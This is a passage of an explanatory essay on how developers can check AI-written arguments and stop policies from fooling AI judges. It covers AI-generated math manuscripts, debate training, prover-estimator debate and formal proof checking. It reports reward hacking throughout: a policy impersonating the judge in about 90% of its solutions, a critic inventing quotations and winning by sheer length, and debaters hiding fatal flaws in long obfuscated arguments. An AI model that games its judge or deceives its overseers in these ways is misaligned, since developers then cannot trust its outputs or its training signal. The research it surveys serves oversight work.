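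Finding the faults may not always require so much expert time. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted as they worked raised many of the same criticisms, including that six failed signals don't rule out all others. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, but it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the strict reviewer would have accepted a good one.

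The human reviews have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But their written criticisms are specific enough that these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain both rejections.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In a much larger case, from mathematics, a computer could do part of the checking. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

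According to the repository's figures, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae's later report credits outside experts.

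The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate could be higher, because nobody could have checked all the others in a day. By late November, it was still unclear how many of the results were correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of them to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. If he is right, the base rate here is far above 5%, and a reader can trust an unchecked manuscript much more than the earlier calculation suggests.

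Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Publishing them would help others estimate how often the model succeeds on a given kind of problem, and so how much checking its next claim needs.

Even deciding what to check took experts' time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The proof may still be right, so an editor who rejects it to save time risks losing a sound result, but checking it could mean spending weeks on a false one.

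If 58% of the manuscripts (about 420) have no formal proof of their main result, and an expert needs 40 hours to check each of these, the checking would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. The 40 hours is a guess, and some short papers would take less. But the model needed the equivalent of only a few hours per result, so it could produce new manuscripts much faster than experts could check them.

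Lean greatly reduces this work, but someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right claim. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, examined the 290 theorems that came with code. In a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), it reported that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

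Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a similar mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, but not the one in the paper.

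When the statement is right, a machine can spare people an enormous amount of checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to check. A day later, the organization that develops Lean said it had run the code and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

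Conceptual arguments rarely allow a saving that large. Lean could confirm almost at once that the Aunt Dahlia argument is valid, but nobody disputes its validity. Experts would still have to judge whether Premise 2 is a purely descriptive claim and whether anyone could know it to be true.

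## Which checks work when there is no answer key?

Experts can't read every argument a policy writes, so developers also need ways to make the AI judge harder to fool. A useful check lowers the judge's false-positive rate but still lets it accept sound new arguments. With such a check, the judge of the Aunt Dahlia argument should reject answer D, which wrongly finds an "ought" in Premise 1. It should still be able to accept answer E, which objects that nobody could know Premise 2 without already knowing what Bertie ought to do.

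### The judge answers first

Even with a prompt that told it to recompute each answer, the small Qwen judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers to a sample of 128 school mathematics problems. Zhou then changed the procedure:

1. The judge writes "My answer:" followed by its own final answer to the problem.
2. It compares that answer with the policy's.
3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

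The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge that followed the same procedure accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. In a stricter version, the Qwen judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones on the full set of 1,319 test problems.

The reason is simple. To accept a wrong answer, the judge has to make the same mistake itself. If it can solve a share *c* of the problems that the policy got wrong, its false-positive rate *F* has a limit:

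*F* ≤ 1 − *c*.

The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems alone, so its limit was about 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. The limit doesn't hold if the policy's answer influences the judge's own, since the judge may then solve fewer problems.

Zhou attributes the earlier failures to this kind of influence, which psychologists call anchoring, but that may not be the whole explanation. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems alone could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored the policy's answers directly had only 256. Some of the improvement in that experiment could have come from the higher token limit.

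The stricter version also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the policy had learned to get wrong answers past the ordinary judge. The method prevented this reward hacking but hardly changed the policy's accuracy in mathematics.

These checks depend on a judge that can do the task itself. In the programming test, where the judge picked the best of 16 programs, having an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own program first reduced the gap between its verdicts and the truth from 38 points to 23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. On a conceptual question, a developer may have no way to tell which of these judges theirs resembles.

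Matching suits school mathematics because each problem has one right answer, and a policy can reach it by an unusual route without losing marks. With conceptual questions, the developer must decide what counts as a match. All five answers to the Aunt Dahlia task agree that the argument fails. If the judge compares only conclusions, it accepts D along with the others. If it compares reasons, and its own answer is that Premise 2 hides an "ought", it rejects D, but it also rejects E.

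The judge's own answer then serves as the reference answer, and it is probably worse than one an expert would have written. Such a judge accepts a sound argument only if it would have come up with the argument itself, which will almost never happen when the argument is absent from all earlier work. Training would teach the policy to write what the judge would have written.

Zhou restricts the method to tasks with final answers that a program can match exactly, and leaves open-ended text to future work. For such text, the judge could commit to a rubric instead of an answer. But if the rubric lists the objections the judge expects, the judge will penalize E in the same way.

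A version that takes less work might have the judge commit to answers about single steps. Before reading D, it could answer "Could Aunt Dahlia believe that Bertie ought to marry Madeline even if he has no such duty?" If it answered yes, it would be less likely to accept D. Before reading E, it could say whether anyone could know that all of a person's moral beliefs are true without first knowing the moral facts. It could answer that without having thought of the objection. Zhou did not test this version, which would need another model to turn the policy's claims into neutral questions. The judge could also still be wrong about the most important step.

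### A critic argues against the answer

Another remedy is debate, in which a second player looks for faults before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training against an AI judge.) They used competition mathematics problems and trained one model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play two roles:

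1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob writes a critique of it, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. If a share *r* of the votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of *r* and Bob receives 1 − *r*.

The judge stayed the same throughout, and neither role's reward depended on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues compared the results with two other kinds of training: one with the judge but no Bob, and one that rewarded correct answers directly.

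| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, though the gain was only two percentage points. The later difference matters more. Accuracy fell from its peak when the judge worked alone but stayed close to its peak under debate. This is important because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

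Without Bob, the policy learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debates before the same judge, Alice did not learn these tricks but still took shortcuts.

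Part of the benefit may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Either change could delay reward hacking, although neither obviously explains the higher peak. The 45% figure is also imprecise because it depends on a single run with true answers.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. His prompt in most runs told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out real gaps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. They also describe a similar experiment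 by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using a one-sided critic in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. The developer uses only Alice's first answer after deployment, so Bob's dishonesty matters only if it harms her training.

It could do so when Alice's argument is new, because the judge then has to work out whether Bob's objections succeed. With a familiar argument, it may remember the standard replies. The danger is that the judge finds bad objections more believable when the argument is unfamiliar, since a critic that lowered every score by the same amount would do no harm. Kenton and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they warn that a judge may find it much harder to separate persuasive arguments from sound ones in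 subjects without a verifiable answer.

Debate still has an advantage over matching, because Alice's argument doesn't have to resemble an existing one. Bob could refute D in a sentence by pointing out that Aunt Dahlia may believe Bertie has a duty he doesn't have. Against E, he could raise the example of the raffle organizer, which is a fair objection that Alice should have a chance to answer.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a version that gives Alice a rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, but it helped with a judge that had no hidden reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its response. Alice's accuracy with that judge nearly matched her accuracy with the standard judge and no rebuttal. A judge facing a new argument may be weak in a similar way, so the extra turn seems worth including there. But a very weak judge may not benefit from debate at all. *When does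 debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A critic can point out a flaw only if it can find one. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that, in debates they ran between people on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

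One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computing. In a slightly adapted version of the example, the dishonest debater argues as follows:

1. No prime number up to *X* divides RSA-2048.
2. No prime number between *X* and the square root of RSA-2048 divides it.
3. So RSA-2048 is prime.

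Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the honest debater knows that one of the premises is false. But a debater who could always identify the false premise could find the factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can also split the ranges into millions of smaller ones, and nearly every claim about them will be true.

The judge can't treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as proof that none exists. It also can't reject every argument whose opponent says "There must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent can say that about a long, sound argument. Random checks don't help much either, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge that checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

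Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a claim that would support the desired answer, sounds like something an honest person would say, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything. A policy could produce the same structure without any plan, by writing long essays in which each claim sounds likely.

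Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the critic's job:

1. One player, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that claim, and the process repeats until a human can judge the claim directly.

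The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In the RSA example, if *X* is equally likely to be above or below the factor, the estimator can give each premise a probability of 50%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't tell which probability is too high, and on average it gains nothing by guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing.

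An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. Suppose a sound argument needs all of its 60 steps, and the steps are independent. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the whole argument has a probability of about 94%. If each has a probability of 99%, the whole argument's probability falls to about 55%, which is too low to rely on.

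An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is more stable. If any three of five pieces are enough to establish the conclusion, lowering the probability of each piece from 90% to 80% lowers the probability of the conclusion only from 99% to 94%.

The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is sound, because it can't separate such arguments from unsound ones of the same form. This could put new arguments at a disadvantage. People have had time to find several independent reasons for a familiar conclusion, while a new argument may rest on a single long chain of steps. E is less likely to be rejected, since it has only a few steps and a human could assess each one directly.

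An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, now among its authors, found the mistake and fixed it for the July 2026 version.

The protocol also has little experimental support so far. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. They report that the debate consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But their starting model had just one billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

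### Steps that a program can check

Flaws are harder to hide when the policy has to list its premises and say which ones each step uses, but layout alone is not enough. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without Bob but required her to write in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary setup without Bob, and she eventually hacked the judge more severely. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

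A stronger method is to have a program check whether each step follows. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 900 artificial logic problems, each with 2 to 19 valid proofs. A language model translates each step of a solution into formal logic. The theorem prover Prover9 then tests whether the step follows from its cited premises, and whether the conclusion follows from all the premises used.

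In one problem, a solution concluded "Controlled" from two facts, which the paper labels "Operational" and "Dispensers". The step needed a rule that the two facts together imply the conclusion, but the solution didn't cite it. The AI judges marked the step as valid, and Prover9 rejected it. Wu and colleagues think the judges silently supplied the missing rule.

That omission was fairly harmless, because the rule was among the premises of the problem. In a philosophical essay, the missing premise may be the one in dispute. An essay might argue that breaking promises makes people miserable, so people ought to keep their promises. A judge that agrees with the conclusion may not notice that a moral premise is missing. A formal check would reveal the gap, unless the translator had already added the premise.

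Judges can also be too strict. In the same problem, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected a valid step that combined three premises at once. When the same model only translated the step and Prover9 checked it, the step passed. This helps new arguments, because a theorem prover accepts any step that follows from its premises, even one nobody has taken before.

Overall, the best version of this method agreed with human annotators on 95.2% of proofs, compared with 83.9% for the best ordinary judge, even though that judge had a reference solution. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, but people should rarely disagree about whether a step follows in formal logic.

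A formal proof doesn't show that the premises are true. Policies can exploit this by putting all the doubtful material into a premise and reasoning perfectly from there. The proof also applies only to the formal statement, which may not mean what the prose says. Consider Premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument, "Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true." A translator could write it in two ways:

- For every claim *p*, if Aunt Dahlia believes that *p*, then *p*.
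- For every sentence *s*, if Aunt Dahlia believes *s*, then *s* is true.

With the first translation, the conclusion follows immediately. With the second, the prover can derive only "The sentence 'Bertie ought to marry Madeline' is true." To conclude that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, it needs a further premise linking the sentence to the duty, and that premise itself contains an "ought". Pigden's point about whether truth is transparent concerns the same choice. The two translations settle the philosophical dispute in different ways, and no theorem prover can determine which is right.

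Translation errors may also be common, as the mismatches between OpenAI's papers and their Lean code suggest. In training, a policy might learn phrasing that the translator turns into a better argument than the one written. Wu and colleagues tested their method on finished solutions and did not use it as a reward.

Many good arguments only make their conclusions likely, or depend on vague terms. LogicGraph deliberately leaves out ambiguity and probabilistic reasoning. A developer who gave full marks only to arguments with a formal proof would therefore teach the policy to avoid much of philosophy. It seems better to use the prover to find missing premises and let the judge or an expert decide whether those premises are acceptable.

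### Fresh ratings from experts

None of these methods teaches the judge to recognize the mistakes that currently fool it. Experts can help with that by rating the policy's latest texts. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train the policy for a limited period and then pause.
2. Have experts rate a sample of its new texts without seeing the judge's scores.
3. Retrain the judge on most of these ratings together with the old ones.
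4. Test the judge on the remaining new ratings, and resume training only if its false-positive rate is low enough.

Old ratings become less useful as the policy changes, because its later mistakes may be more convincing, as they were in Zhou's experiment.

The evidence that retraining would work on arguments is indirect. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a few hundred ratings were enough to improve the small model, which suggests each round of retraining could need fairly few. But nobody had trained a policy to fool that judge, so the result doesn't show whether retraining can keep up with a policy that is still changing. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than updating a reward model during training, because the critic improves along with the policy, but they did not compare the two methods.

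The size of each sample limits what experts can find. If a share *f* of the texts contains a certain trick, a random sample of *n* texts includes it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A sample of 300 texts has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a trick that appears in 1% of texts, but only a 26% chance for a trick that appears in 0.1%. Even three or four examples may be too few for the judge to learn from. Developers could improve their chances by including more texts with unusually high scores, or texts on which judges disagree. At 10 minutes each, 300 ratings would take 50 hours, and 10 rounds would take 500. New arguments would probably take longer to rate.

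A retrained judge may also learn too narrow a lesson, such as distrusting a few particular phrases. The developer needs to test the judge on tricks from later rounds as well as on more examples of the tricks it has already seen.

Experts can recognize a sound argument even if the judge would never have produced it, so this check has the best chance of sparing E. But if experts rate only the texts that the judge accepted, they will correct its false positives and never learn about the sound arguments it rejected.

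Finding those arguments takes a lot of reading. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 new arguments are sound, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. It rejects 865 arguments, of which 10 are sound. A random sample of 200 rejected arguments would contain about two sound ones, and reading the sample would take more than 33 hours at 10 minutes per argument.

The experts' blind spots also matter, because a judge that learns from the experts will pass their preferences on to the policy. Using several raters with different views would reduce this problem. The raters would also need enough time, because a text that fools the judge may also fool a hurried human.

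### Comparing the checks

The table summarizes the comparison. "Spares" means that a sound new argument has a fair chance of a good score.

| Check | What it catches | Main cost | Does it spare sound new arguments? | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers first | Wrong answers that the judge can avoid making itself | A judge that can do the task | No, if it has to match reasons; yes, if only a final answer has to match | Training on school mathematics |
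| Debate with a critic | Errors that the critic can find and explain briefly | Slower training, and limits on the critic | Partly; the judge may believe bad objections to them | Training on competition mathematics |
| Prover-estimator debate | Long arguments with flaws that neither side can locate | A complicated protocol that has yet to work in training | Only if they are stable | A mathematical proof |
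| Formal checking | Missing premises and steps that don't follow | Translation, and human review of the premises | Yes for deductive arguments; it can't assess many others | Tests on artificial logic problems |
| Fresh expert ratings | Whatever the experts notice in the sample | Many hours of expert time in every round | Yes, if the experts also read rejected texts | Retraining a judge on a fixed set of critiques |

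Developers can combine these checks, using each where it works best. For D, a judge that had first committed to an answer about Premise 1 would have a reason to reject the critique, and a critic could give the judge the same reason. For E, a formal check could confirm that the conclusion follows from the general claim about how people know that someone's beliefs are true. The critic would then use the raffle example against that claim, and experts could spend their time on whether moral beliefs are different.
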